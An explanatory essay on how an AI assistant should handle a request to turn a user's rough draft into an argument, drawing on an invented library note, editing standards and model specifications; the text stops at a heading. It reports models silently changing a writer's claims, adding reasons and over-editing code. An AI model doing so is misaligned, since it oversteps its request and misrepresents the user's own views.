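# Authorship and deference when an AI restructures a user's own argument

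## A messy draft and a request for help

People often ask an AI assistant for help with unfinished writing, such as notes typed on a phone, half an argument, or a letter that wanders. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write by predicting what comes next. It can replace a draft with a better organised one as easily as it can correct the spelling. A new order and a new main point may persuade more readers, but they may also make a case the writer never meant to make. Correcting only the mistakes preserves the writer's case, though the result may not persuade anyone.

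The note below is invented. Its writer is a resident who has heard that the council means to close a branch library.

> ok so the library on Marsh Lane, they want to shut it in April. My mum went every Tuesday after dad died, she didnt even borrow much, she just sat by the radiator and did the crossword and Jean on the desk knew her name. The council says only 212 people a week use it and I'm not going to pretend thats a lot. And I know theres no money, I've seen the budget, I'm not stupid. But its not a shop is it. Just because its only a few people doesnt mean you dont owe it to them. Anyway 212 is still 212 people, where do they go, the central one is two buses, mum couldnt have done that. And funny how the site is right next to the new flats, I'd like to know who's been talking to who.

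Underneath, the resident has typed: "help me make this into a proper argument".

### Two poor returns

Here is one thing an assistant might send back (also invented, like the second version further down).

> Marsh Lane Library is good value for money, and closing it would be a false economy. The branch receives more than 11,000 visits a year, and many of its users would need to take two buses to reach the nearest alternative. The council faces real financial pressure, but the modest savings from closure must be weighed against the harm to isolated older residents, who rely on the library for social contact.

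A councillor would find this version easier to read than the resident's note, and most people would probably call it better writing, but it makes a different argument. The resident admitted that 212 people a week is not many, then argued that the number does not settle the matter. The tidy version starts with the number, multiplied by 52 so that it looks bigger, and the rest of the argument depends on it. If the council replies that 11,000 visits is low for a branch library, that would weaken the tidy version but not the resident's argument, which already accepts that few people visit.

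There are smaller problems too. The assistant describes the savings as modest, though nobody told it they were. It turns one widow by a radiator into a population of isolated older residents. It also drops the suspicion about the flats without telling the resident, though dropping it may well be wise, since the resident offers no evidence for it.

The other return keeps everything.

> OK, so they want to shut the library on Marsh Lane in April. My mum went every Tuesday after Dad died. She didn't even borrow much; she just sat by the radiator and did the crossword, and Jean on the desk knew her name. [...] And it's funny how the site is right next to the new flats. I'd like to know who's been talking to whom.

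This version only proofreads the ramble, but the resident asked for an argument. The note's best idea, that the council can owe a service to a few people, is still in the middle with no reason to support it. The visitor figure still appears twice, first as an admission and then as a plea, so a reader can't tell which side it supports. The last thing a councillor reads is an accusation. Someone could defend this version as respect for the writer's words, but a spellchecker would have preserved them about as well, and this version adds "whom", a word the writer doesn't use.

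Real revisions can look a lot like the tidy version. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three commercial models revise them using an expert's feedback. One student set out four objections to the cars and then concluded in favour of them. When asked for a general revision, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini moved the verdict to the first sentence and reduced the four objections to a clause about the technology being "imperfect". It ended by calling continued investment and deployment "the responsible course", a recommendation that was not in the student's paragraph.

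### Words for what changed

A few terms help describe exactly what went wrong in each version.

A *claim* is a statement the writer puts forward as true, with a certain strength and scope. "My mum went every Tuesday" is a claim about one woman. "The library is a vital social hub for isolated older residents" is about many people, and the resident would need different evidence for it. A change in strength is as easy to miss as a change in scope. Another of the students wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America is not ready for self-driving cars. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, to correct the grammar only, it returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. The model kept the conclusion, although it no longer followed. It also removed the "perhaps" and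 added a condition about waiting until the cars can be introduced efficiently.

*Stance* is the position a text takes on a question, including how strongly it takes it. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measure stance by splitting it into a proposition (a plain declarative statement) and an attitude to that proposition, on a five-step scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The resident disagrees with the proposition "the council should close the Marsh Lane branch", and the tidy version also expresses disagreement. A check on stance alone would therefore pass the tidy version, or at most flag the strength of its disagreement, and would miss most of what is wrong with it.

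It would miss the *framing*, which is the choice of what a question is about and which considerations count most. The resident's question is what a council owes to people who depend on it, even when they are few, and the tidy version replaces this with whether the branch is worth its cost. Both framings support keeping the library open, but for different reasons, and they commit the writer to different things later. Someone who has argued that the branch is good value for money has little to say if the council produces a cheaper alternative, or if next year's figure is 150.

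*Voice* means the habits of wording, tone and self-reference by which a reader could recognise the writer. In the note, it shows in "I'm not stupid", "funny how" and the mention of Jean on the desk, which a stranger to the place could not have included. The tidy version never uses "I".

The remaining terms describe what the assistant does to a draft. *Polishing* improves grammar and wording without changing the claims, order or emphasis. The second version is almost entirely polishing. *Restructuring* changes which points are included, their order or how they connect. An assistant that moved "its not a shop" to the top, and put the visitor figure after it as an objection to answer, would be restructuring. *Synthesis* supplies a thesis or organising idea that the writer's material did not state. "Closing Marsh Lane Library would be a false economy" is synthesis because the resident never claimed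 that closing the branch would cost more than it saves.

The line between restructuring and synthesis is not always sharp, and one sentence in the note is a borderline case. "Just because its only a few people doesnt mean you dont owe it to them" is only part of a principle, because it doesn't explain why the council owes anything or how few people would be too few. An assistant could write "a council can owe a service to people even when they are few" and fairly say that it had only tidied the grammar of an existing thought. If it wrote "a council has a duty of care to residents isolated by bereavement", it would have added a fairly specific reason of its own, and the argument would no longer be the user's.

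### How a language model produces a revision

A language model writes a text once, from left to right, as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), each predicted from everything before it. To revise a draft in the ordinary way, the model takes the instruction and the draft as its prompt and writes a complete new text from the first word. A sentence such as "Jean on the desk knew her name" stays in the draft only if the model predicts the same words again. Some models edit differently. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) describes a model that lists its edits after the original text. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained a model that moves a cursor through the draft, inserting and deleting, so that it doesn't have to rewrite unchanged text. Diab compared this cursor model with a rewriter of the same size trained on the same examples. On requests to make wording more neutral, the rewriter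 changed text that it should have kept. But the rewriter was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct sentences alone. Given sentences that already matched the reference correction, the larger rewriter returned 26% of them unchanged on one test set and 48% on another, against 4% and 33% for the cursor model. These models were tiny compared with the ones behind chat assistants, so the results may not carry over, but they suggest that editing in place doesn't by itself prevent unnecessary changes.

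A model can also write out a whole text afresh without making unnecessary changes. The evidence comes from computer code, where the smallest correct repair can be known in advance. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave leading models programs with a bug and asked them to fix it. Many did, but they changed much more than the request called for, which is called over-editing. They added checks, rearranged intermediate steps and altered the surrounding logic. The amount of over-editing varied widely. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more than four times as much excess change as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which combined a high rate of correct repairs with small edits. So over-editing seems to come at least partly from how developers train a model, and they could presumably train it differently. Prose is harder, because nobody can say in advance what the smallest correct repair of the library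 note would be.

### How much of AI use is writing help

Writing makes up 28.1% of all ChatGPT use worldwide and 39.6% of work-related use, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026), which draws on data OpenAI now publishes regularly. That data covers only accounts that individuals manage for themselves, so it leaves out most corporate use (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). An earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. It found that writing, practical guidance and information-seeking together made up nearly 80% of them, and that writing was by far the most common work task. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

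Much of what counts as "writing" looks nothing like the library note, including translation, fiction and messages composed from scratch. Ma and colleagues classified 33.2% of 37,845 Australian conversations as writing. Requests to edit or critique a text the user had supplied made up 8.1% of the conversations, or about a quarter of the writing. The people in this sample had accepted free chatbot access in return for sharing their logs, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Editing makes up a much larger share of office use. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace assistant in one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter of them asked it to edit text. The wider category of refining existing content had grown from under 22% of prompts to 28.5% over the summer of 2025.

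None of these categories isolates requests like the resident's. The closest count comes from a small study of story writing, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), which followed 100 people who had an AI tool available while they wrote. It classed 38% of their 357 requests as editing, which included condensing and restructuring, and only 3% as spelling and grammar checks. If argument is like fiction in this respect, people who bring a draft to an assistant seldom want only spelling and grammar fixes. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) found that students planning academic work also use AI for structure. It gives 54% for asking for an outline to start from, which it counts as shallow engagement, and 46% for having AI order or reorganise points, which it counts as deep engagement.

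### Who decides what the argument is

The obvious answer is the resident, and developers largely agree. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says the model should respect users' right to decide things within their own life and purview, and should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In an example close to this case, a person who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want substantive changes to the content. In another, an assistant fixing one bug in code should point out any others it notices, but need not fix them.

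The resident's request is harder than either because "Make this into a proper argument" does ask for changes of substance. Somebody has to choose which point comes first, what purpose the visitor figure serves and whether to keep the mother in. The resident has left some of these choices to the assistant without saying how many, so the practical question is which ones it may make without being asked.

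This matters more because people mostly don't correct what the AI returns. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs of political opinion. They gave each person an AI-written paragraph on the same question and asked them to edit it until it reflected their view. Participants changed the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, usually very little. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

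A writer's approval of an AI's version is fairly weak evidence that the argument was the writer's to begin with. In the experiment, the model sometimes saw the writer's full paragraph, sometimes only bullet points and sometimes only a rating from 0 to 100, and Röttger and colleagues found that a majority preferred the AI text in every condition. A rating contains no reasons, so the model had to guess them, and people accepted its guesses anyway. The resident might likewise read the value-for-money version and think it says what they were trying to say. They may be right, since someone else can sometimes put a person's point better than they could, but their approval alone isn't a good reason to let the assistant decide more.

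The assistant can fix the apostrophes in the library note without asking. It can probably reorder the points too, since the resident asked for an argument and could easily see the new order. Resting the case on the visitor figure is a much bigger step, because it replaces the resident's reason with another. The suspicion about the flats may be the most awkward to handle, because keeping it could embarrass the resident in front of the council, but silently cutting it would withdraw an accusation the resident chose to make.

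## How human editors and teachers decide how far to go

Professional editors agree with the client on how deeply to edit before they start. The lightest edit only corrects errors, while the heaviest may restructure the whole manuscript. Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024) divides this range into four stages: structural editing, stylistic editing, copy editing and proofreading. The UK's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP, 2025) also recognises developmental editing, which helps an author work out how to get a message across to a particular audience. Here is roughly what each would mean for the library note.

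| Kind of editing | What the editor works on | On the library note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofreading | Errors that remain in a finished, laid-out text | Catch a missing apostrophe |
| Copyediting | Spelling, grammar, punctuation, consistency | Correct "its not a shop" and "after dad died" |
| Stylistic or line editing | Clarity and flow of sentences and paragraphs | Break up the long sentence about the mother |
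| Structural or substantive editing | Order and content of the whole piece | Open with what the council owes to a few people, and use the visitor figure once |
| Developmental editing | What the piece is for and what it should put across | Ask whether the letter is about that duty or about the site next to the flats |

Editors Canada lets a structural editor cut repetition, fill gaps and reorder everything, but no editor at any depth may alter the intended meaning. Rewriting, which it defines as "writing new material based on content that has been supplied", falls outside the four stages of editing. The value-for-money version of the library note is rewriting in this sense, so asking for a deeper edit wouldn't have justified it. However, Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* includes "writing original material" among the things a structural editor may do, either as a suggestion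 or as a draft for the writer. New sentences therefore seem to be acceptable as long as they serve the author's purpose.

### Agreeing on the depth

Buehler (1981) complained in *Defining Terms in Technical Editing* that terms for stages of editing, such as "copy editing", had no commonly understood meaning, and they still don't. CIEP's *Membership Codes* (2024) divide copyediting into three levels, the deepest of which includes reconstruction and rewriting. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Editing and proofreading* includes neither in copyediting, so two clients could ask for "a copyedit" and get back very different documents.

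Mary Fran Buehler worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which runs space missions for NASA and had its own editors for technical reports. The laboratory's solution was to give each manuscript a number. Buehler (1977), in *Controlled flexibility in technical editing*, described nine types of edit, grouped into five levels, and Robert Van Buren and Buehler set out the scheme in full in *The levels of edit, second edition* (1980). The levels are cumulative. Level 5 covers only coordination (estimates, costs, tracking production) and compliance with the laboratory's policy. Level 4 adds checks that the parts of a report match each other and that the pages are fit to print. Level 3 adds clarification of the copy and formatting, and level 2 adds mechanical style and language. Only level 1 includes the substantive edit, in which the editor reviews the content for coherence, emphasis,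 subordination and parallelism. An engineer whose report carried a 2 could therefore expect better grammar and the same argument. (CIEP numbers its levels the other way round, with 1 as the lightest, which rather supports Buehler's complaint.)

Another US national laboratory uses a similar scheme today. In NLR's *Levels of Edit* (2026), a moderate edit includes reviewing a document's structure and identifying problems with it, but only a heavy edit includes restructuring. An assistant could likewise point out the problem with the visitor figure and leave the fix to the resident.

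Freelance editors usually work from a brief rather than a numerical limit. The Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) expects the brief to state the level of edit, the tasks and the limits of the editor's responsibility. If the client writes nothing down, CIEP advises the editor to confirm their understanding in writing. Editors Canada warns that clients sometimes request a different level of editing from the one the text needs, and tells editors to negotiate the level before they begin.

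CIEP's deepest level of editing requires the publisher and the author to have already agreed that rewriting is necessary, and CIEP has in mind an author who is "primarily an information provider". That description fits an engineer with test results but only partly fits the resident, who supplied an argument about what a council owes people as well as information about the buses and the radiator.

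In a table that the editor Devan Jensen adapted from Amy Einsohn's *The Copyeditor's Handbook*, a heavy edit allows an editor to rewrite any ineffective passage, but the editor still needs the author's approval before an overhaul and should point out any revision that may affect the argument. Jensen's accompanying exercise, which asks for light, medium and heavy edits of one short paragraph, helps show why. The paragraph's writer reports that "in my personal experience" two readings of galleys and two of page proofs catch 99 percent of errors, and that the remaining mistakes, such as "the wrong numbers for ordering merchandise", cause trouble.

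In the model answer for the light edit, the editor keeps the personal experience and asks the author whether "incorrect catalog numbers" would be clearer. The heavy edit is much shorter and reads better, but it broadens one claim by turning one person's experience into a general statement with "usually", and possibly changes a fact by turning the ordering numbers into "incorrect phone numbers". The editor queries neither change. Both appear in an answer key for editors, although the phone numbers may just be a slip.

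### The author query

An author query is a question an editor asks the author instead of making a silent change, or when a change needs the author's approval. According to *What are queries, and how should an author respond?* (Tomlinson, 2024), copyeditors ask when something seems to be missing, when the text contradicts itself or assumes too much knowledge, or when they can't tell what the author means. They correct spelling, punctuation and simple factual slips such as dates without asking. Many queries are small, such as Tomlinson's example of one pointing out that the author promised six variables but listed five.

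Other queries concern matters the editor isn't qualified to judge. An editor asked The Chicago Manual of Style how to tell whether "geographies", used in a business document to mean regions, was jargon worth keeping or simply silly. The answer was that a nonspecialist editor mostly shouldn't decide, and should ask the author whether the word is the industry's current term.

The wording of a query affects how useful the answer is. In *Querying the Author*, Powers (2001) describes a manuscript with the sentence "Institutional change is as pervasive as it is rare." Another editor had told the author that this was contradictory and asked what it meant. Powers instead drafted a version in which change is pervasive "when it occurs" and rare "in the life of a society", and asked whether that was right. Powers explained in the query that "pervasive" can mean "all the time" as easily as "everywhere",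 so the original could seem to contradict itself. The author could approve the change with one word, and the explanation would help them see whether Powers had guessed wrong.

A ready-made answer also makes it easy for an author to agree without thinking. Going by Röttger and colleagues' experiment, an author will probably agree with a proposed revision more often than they should. Asking "what do you mean?" makes more work for the author but doesn't suggest an answer.

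Editors try not to ask authors too many questions. Editors Canada tells them to do as much work as they can to keep queries down, and Tomlinson admits that answering queries can be "tedious in the extreme". Editors also leave some corrections unexplained. One of Powers's authors had written a sentence that literally meant no company would face any of the obstacles in the book. Powers fixed it without mentioning the mistake, because an explanation would have seemed snide to the author. But Powers did ask about a clause Powers had added on why it matters to know which obstacles a company faces, since the author hadn't written it.

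Editing practice also offers an answer to the awkward question of the flats. Editors Canada expects editors to resolve or flag possible defamation, and CIEP tells them to report suspected libel to the client, who then decides. The resident's hint may fall well short of libel, but the same approach works. An assistant could leave the line out and attach a query like this (invented) one:

> I left out the line about the new flats because it hints at a deal and you don't give evidence of one. Do you want it back? You could also ask the council what it plans for the site.

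### Teachers and the ideal text

Extensive rewriting is harder for a writing teacher to justify than for an editor, because the teacher is trying to improve the writer as well as the text.

*Responding to Student Writing* (Sommers, 1982) reports a study, conducted with Lil Brannon and Cyril Knoblauch, of how thirty-five teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma commented on drafts. The researchers interviewed some of the teachers and students, and had all the teachers comment on the same three essays. Sommers found that comments often drew students away from what they had set out to say and towards working out what the teacher wanted.

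In one example, a teacher corrected the sentences in a student's paragraph about the popularity of the Super Bowl and, in the margin, told the student to develop the paragraph further. The student was supposed to polish sentences that the expansion would replace. Other comments were so general that they could have applied to any essay.

The researchers also ran one essay through Writer's Workbench, a set of twenty-three programs from Bell Laboratories that checked spelling, punctuation and style. The programs couldn't understand what the student meant, but Sommers found their comments calm and reasonable compared with the teachers', which were often hostile and arbitrary.

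Sommers wanted teachers to respond to drafts by "forcing students back into the chaos" so that they rethink the structure and meaning. In one example, a student had argued that nuclear power was an unpleasant necessity, and also that it was quite safe and should be the main source of energy. Sommers wanted the teacher to point out that each argument undermines the other, and then let the student sort it out. The library note has a similar problem with its visitor figure. Sommers's study is better as a description than as a test, because it doesn't compare students who received this kind of comment with students who didn't.

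Brannon and Knoblauch (1982) argue in *On Students' Rights to Their Own Texts* that readers grant established writers an authority that students rarely get. Someone who enjoyed Dylan Thomas's "Fern Hill" will work harder at one of his obscure poems and treat the difficulty as a problem of interpretation, not the poet's failure. Teachers judge a student's draft by its distance from an "ideal text" they have in mind, as Neal, O'Neill and Schendel (2007) summarise the argument in *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment*. Brannon and Knoblauch supported this partly with forty teachers' responses to a single student essay. They wanted teachers to respond as readers and help students pursue their own purposes.

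University writing centres, where students bring drafts to a tutor, developed the most hands-off version of this view. In *The Idea of a Writing Center* (1984), Stephen North objected to colleagues who treated the centre as a repair shop for bad papers. He thought the tutor's job was to produce better writers, with better writing secondary. Jeff Brooks turned this into practical advice in *Minimalist Tutoring* (1991). He advised tutors to sit beside the student, keep the paper closer to the student than to themselves, have the student read it aloud, and preferably not hold a pencil. Brooks thought a tutor who improves the paper may have been a good editor but has done little for the student.

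Linda Shamoon and Deborah Burns replied in *A Critique of Pure Tutoring* (1995) that experts in other fields often teach by showing. In a music masterclass, the teacher may play the passage, and the student learns by listening and trying it. Burns recalled getting the most useful help with a master's thesis from an openly directive supervisor, who replaced some of Burns's words with better ones. A student who has never seen how historians qualify a claim can't discover it through a tutor's questions, because this method relies on the student already half knowing the answer. I think this is the strongest objection to Brooks, and it applies well beyond universities.

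Some evidence bears on this dispute, though little of it directly tests the two styles of tutoring. Neal and colleagues describe a study by Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford of 3,000 papers from 300 teachers, in which most of the marking corrected the paper rather than teaching the student to avoid the error next time. That fits Sommers's complaint, but Larry Beason compared the first and final drafts of 20 students and found that their revisions didn't necessarily reflect the feedback, so teachers may take over a text less completely than Sommers feared.

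The best evidence on directness comes from schools. In *A Meta-Analysis of Writing Instruction for Adolescent Students* (2007), Steve Graham and Dolores Perin pooled experiments with pupils in grades 4 to 12. Explicitly teaching strategies for planning and revising improved writing quality by 0.82 standard deviations, a large effect. The process approach, which gives pupils more freedom to draft and revise, improved it by 0.32, and studying model texts by 0.25. Telling pupils how to write therefore seems to work better than leaving them to find out, which favours Shamoon and Burns. But the small effect for model texts counts against their idea that students learn by imitating experts, and none of these results shows that students learn from having a tutor rewrite their sentences.

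### Lish and Carver

Gordon Lish's editing of Raymond Carver is probably the best documented case of an editor remaking a writer's work. Lish published Carver's story "Neighbors" in *Esquire* in 1971 and later became his editor at Knopf. In the spring of 1980 Carver sent him the manuscript of a new collection and told him not to worry about taking a pencil to the stories if he could make them better.

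Lish cut Carver's manuscript by more than half over two rounds of editing, according to William Stull and Maureen Carroll, the scholars who later reconstructed the original. He also changed titles and endings. He cut "A Small, Good Thing" by 78% and renamed it "The Bath". In Carver's version, a car hits a boy on his birthday, and he dies in hospital. A baker who knows nothing about it keeps telephoning the parents about the cake they ordered. They go to the bakery to confront him, and he apologises, gives them warm rolls and talks with them until morning. Lish's version ends with a phone call while the boy is still in hospital. Mostly by cutting, Lish turned a story about consolation into one about dread.

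Carver stayed up all night with the second edit, and on 8 July 1980 he wrote to Lish asking him to stop production. He conceded that many of the stories were better than before, but friends had already read the longer versions, and the stories were tied to his recovery from alcoholism. He feared that he might never write again if the book came out in that form. Within a week he wrote that he was thrilled about the book, and Knopf published it in 1981, mostly as Lish had edited it, under the title *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love*. The book made Carver famous and carried only his name. Nobody knows quite why he gave way, but Lish was his friend, his champion and his route into print, which must have made it hard to insist.

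The next time, Carver did insist. He told Lish in 1982 that he couldn't undergo another "surgical amputation and transplant", and Lish edited *Cathedral* (1983) much more lightly. The book included the full "A Small, Good Thing", which won first prize in that year's O. Henry Awards.

The whole manuscript was published in 2009 as *Beginners*, after a long effort by Carver's widow, the poet Tess Gallagher. Critics disagreed about it. Stephen King, reviewing Carver's collected stories in the *New York Times*, strongly preferred the original of "A Small, Good Thing" and called Lish's version a cheat. Giles Harvey argued in the *New York Review of Books* that *Beginners* had not helped Carver and had mainly shown how good an editor Lish was. In a 2015 interview with the *Paris Review*, Lish similarly dismissed the idea that Carver would have had such attention without him.

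Carver's own choices don't fully support either camp. When he selected stories for *Where I'm Calling From* (1988), he used the long version of "A Small, Good Thing" but kept Lish's version of the title story from the 1981 book. That version was already famous, so the choice is weak evidence of what he preferred, but it suggests that he could accept very deep cuts when he was the one deciding. Harvey may well be right about the prose, but that doesn't answer the letter of 8 July, in which Carver granted that many of the edits were improvements and still asked Lish to stop.

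### What carries over to an AI

The resident's request, "help me make this into a proper argument", doesn't specify a level of edit. An assistant can do what CIEP advises when a client writes nothing down, and state its understanding: it will reorder the points and fix the grammar, but keep the reason the resident gave. It can also query the writer, as editors do, and this should be quicker in a chat, where the writer can answer in seconds. Some AI tools can already return comments and tracked changes.

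The teachers' debate applies to AI assistants only when the user wants to learn. A student practising for an exam may benefit more from Sommers's kind of comment than from a finished paragraph. The resident is trying to save a library by April, and an assistant that declined to do the writing would mostly be unhelpful.

An editor usually knows more about the writer than an assistant does. Lish had known Carver for more than a decade and could phone him. An assistant may have one note, and can't tell from it whether "I'm not stupid" is how the resident always talks or something they would be embarrassed to see in a letter to the council. Editors also tend to work with a third party. In CIEP's codes the client is often a publisher, who agrees the level of edit with the author and steps in if there is a dispute. The resident is both client and author, so nobody else will notice if the argument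 has changed.

Refusing an AI's change should be easier than refusing Lish's, because the writer isn't risking a book contract or a friendship, but the writer has to notice the change first. Carver knew his stories well and spent a night comparing the versions. The resident types the note on a phone, gets a finished letter back within seconds and may send it the same evening.

An assistant's habits matter more than an editor's because an assistant helps far more people. Lish had strong tastes, but he could only work on so many manuscripts, and a writer who disliked his tastes could look for an editor with different ones. An editor who always turned arguments about duty into arguments about value for money might spoil a few dozen letters a year. If the model behind ChatGPT did the same, it could spoil the letters of a large share of the people who ask it for this kind of help, and few of them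 would see each other's letters and notice the resemblance.

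## How an assistant works out what kind of help is wanted

The resident's whole request is "help me make this into a proper argument". A freelance editor given so little instruction would write back and agree the level of edit first. An assistant usually starts straight away, so it has to work out how heavily to edit from that request and whatever else it can see, mostly the note itself.

### What the wording allows

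The verb in a request is usually the best clue to what kind of help the user wants. Requests to fix, polish, tighten or organise a text, or to make it hold up, allow quite different changes.

A request to "fix this" covers things that are wrong. In the library note, that includes "its not a shop" and "didnt", but not "funny how", which could be made more dignified but isn't an error. Arguments can have faults too, and a reader could fairly call the note's two uses of the visitor figure a fault. But there are several ways to repair it, some of which the resident might dislike, so an assistant told only to fix the note should probably correct the grammar and mention the figure separately.

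When a user asks for "polish", the assistant can improve sentences that are correct but clumsy, such as the long one about the mother, but it should change only the wording.

A request to "tighten" also allows cutting, which is riskier than it sounds because words that look unnecessary often set the strength of a claim. For example, "I'm not going to pretend thats a lot" could pass for filler, but it is where the resident concedes the council's best point.

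If a user asks the assistant to "organise" an argument, the assistant may move points, group them and say each one once, but not add new reasons, such as the modest savings in the tidy version.

A writer who says "Make this hold up" is asking the assistant to look for claims that an opponent could refute. The assistant can support such a claim, answer the objection, narrow the claim or drop it, and the writer hasn't said which. Supporting it usually takes facts that only the writer has. The resident, for example, may know three neighbours who couldn't manage two buses. So the assistant is usually left with the other three options, of which narrowing is the easiest.

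The resident's request falls somewhere between "organise" and "make this hold up". "Proper" might mean "not a ramble", or it might mean "one the council can't dismiss". The word "this" is more useful because it refers to the note, which shows that the resident wanted help with an existing argument. If the resident had typed "write me an argument for keeping the library open", that would have been a request for the best case the assistant could find, and the value-for-money letter would have been a reasonable answer.

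### Clues outside the request

People use editing verbs loosely, and many type "polish" when they want a rewrite. When the verb is misleading, an assistant can use the rest of the conversation to work out what the user wants.

The purpose of a text determines what counts as a fault in it. A letter to a council has to make clear what the writer wants, and the library note never quite does. If the same note were a diary entry or something to read aloud at the mother's funeral, it wouldn't need a request, and the visitor figure would seem out of place.

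The state of the draft shows how many decisions the writer has already made. Somebody chose the order of a letter with a greeting, paragraphs and a signature, whereas a single block of text typed on a phone follows the order in which things came to mind, so rearranging it overrides very little. The content of a rough draft can still be carefully thought out, though. The resident's admission about the 212 people is careful despite the careless punctuation, and it is the best part of the draft. An assistant that treats rough prose as rough thinking will replace it.

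The audience affects how much the text has to explain. Councillors know the budget but have never met Jean, so the resident could add half a sentence saying who Jean is. A neighbour would not need that explanation.

Earlier turns in the conversation can settle what the request leaves open. If the resident had written "I don't want this to be about money" two messages earlier, the value-for-money version would be plainly wrong. Similarly, a resident who asked for a full rewrite of one letter and then pastes in another with "and this one?" probably wants the same again. But earlier turns can mislead when the new request is different. If the resident had instead written "just the commas this time", the earlier request for a full rewrite would no longer apply.

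When the clues disagree, it is reasonable for the assistant to consider how much harm each mistake would do. If it only proofreads a rambling letter, the resident can easily see that the letter still rambles and ask for more help. A change to the reason behind the argument is harder to notice, especially in a letter that reads well. So an assistant that isn't sure should usually assume the user wants fewer changes to the text's claims, but it can be bolder about changing their order.

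### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a document called the Model Spec. The default behaviours in the first version, published in May 2024, already included "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). The rules below come from the much longer version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has revised the Spec since, most recently on 18 August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list no changes about editing, and the revisions they describe mostly concern teenagers, false premises and what a model should tell people about its own limits.

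The passage closest to the resident's case is about requests to "transform" a text, such as by translating, annotating or reformatting it. The assistant should leave alone everything the user didn't ask it to change. In a chat, it may also tell the user that other changes are warranted. OpenAI illustrates this with a short piece of code meant to find the smallest number in a list. The code starts from zero, so it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. A user asks only for type annotations (labels saying what sort of value each variable holds). The good answer adds the labels, leaves the bug in place and points it out underneath. If the request comes from a program that will use the output directly, the assistant should leave the bug and add no comment.

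That works fairly well for "fix the spelling" and "polish this", and Anthropic's constitution for Claude leads to much the same result in its example of a person who wants better flow. But a request for a proper argument is hardly a transformation in this sense, because the user has asked for substantive changes without specifying them.

OpenAI's rule about incomplete instructions is more useful here. It separates actions that are logically necessary to fulfil a request from actions that the request doesn't clearly imply. The assistant should mention the necessary actions and go ahead with them, but ask before taking the others. Turning the library note into an argument requires choosing an order, so the assistant can reorder it and say so. The request doesn't require a new reason for keeping the branch open, so the assistant should ask before adding one.

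OpenAI also tells its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. Taken alone, this could justify almost anything. The resident wants to save a library, for example, and a model might decide that the value-for-money case is more likely to save it. OpenAI limits the rule by forbidding models to pursue a user's goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". In its example, a user has fallen out with a colleague, and the assistant can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague itself.

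One of OpenAI's examples conflicts slightly with this restraint. A user who is fed up with missing promotions asks for a resignation letter to hand in the next day. In the answer OpenAI prefers, the assistant recalls from earlier conversations that the user is saving for a house, and it suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI counts writing the letter straight away as a violation. This differs from quietly writing a milder letter, because the assistant is open about its doubts and the user can insist. Still, the example shows how far OpenAI will let earlier conversations change how the assistant reads a plain request.

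In September 2025, OpenAI added two further rules for agents, meaning assistants that take actions such as booking travel or editing files. The first requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, much as a consultant works to an agreed scope. The assistant must ask before going further, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that the user must confirm every trivial step, because people then get used to approving everything. The same warning applies to an assistant that asks about each comma in a user's draft.

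Under the other rule, the assistant should limit side effects, prefer actions it can undo, and avoid "bad surprises", which OpenAI describes as unexpected and lasting harms that the user may not have meant to allow. OpenAI's examples include deleting files and sending emails. A changed argument isn't on the list, but it would fit the description if the resident sent the letter before noticing the change. An assistant has more reason to be careful when it edits the resident's only copy than when it returns a new version in a chat, which leaves the old note intact.

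OpenAI forbids a model to steer a user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible ways of doing so. The tidy library letter emphasises the number and omits the duty. But the rule seems to be meant for a model with an agenda, and a model could produce that letter merely from a habit of turning every local dispute into a question of cost. It isn't clear that OpenAI's wording covers such a habit, though the difference hardly matters to the people whose letters are altered.

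OpenAI also limits how far a model may tailor a political text to its reader. An assistant may write persuasively for a broad audience, but it must not exploit a particular person's insecurities to change their political views. It can write the resident a letter aimed at councillors in general, but a letter that exploits one councillor's fear of losing their seat would probably break the rule.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well six OpenAI models follow the Spec, using 596 short prompts that covered 225 of its clauses. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was widest, at almost 30 percentage points, in the section "Do the best work", which contains the rule on transforming text. That section also covers factual accuracy and creativity, so the gap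 may have little to do with editing. The test averaged fewer than three prompts per clause, so it provides little evidence about any one rule, and the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also scored highest. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

### What happens when the request changes

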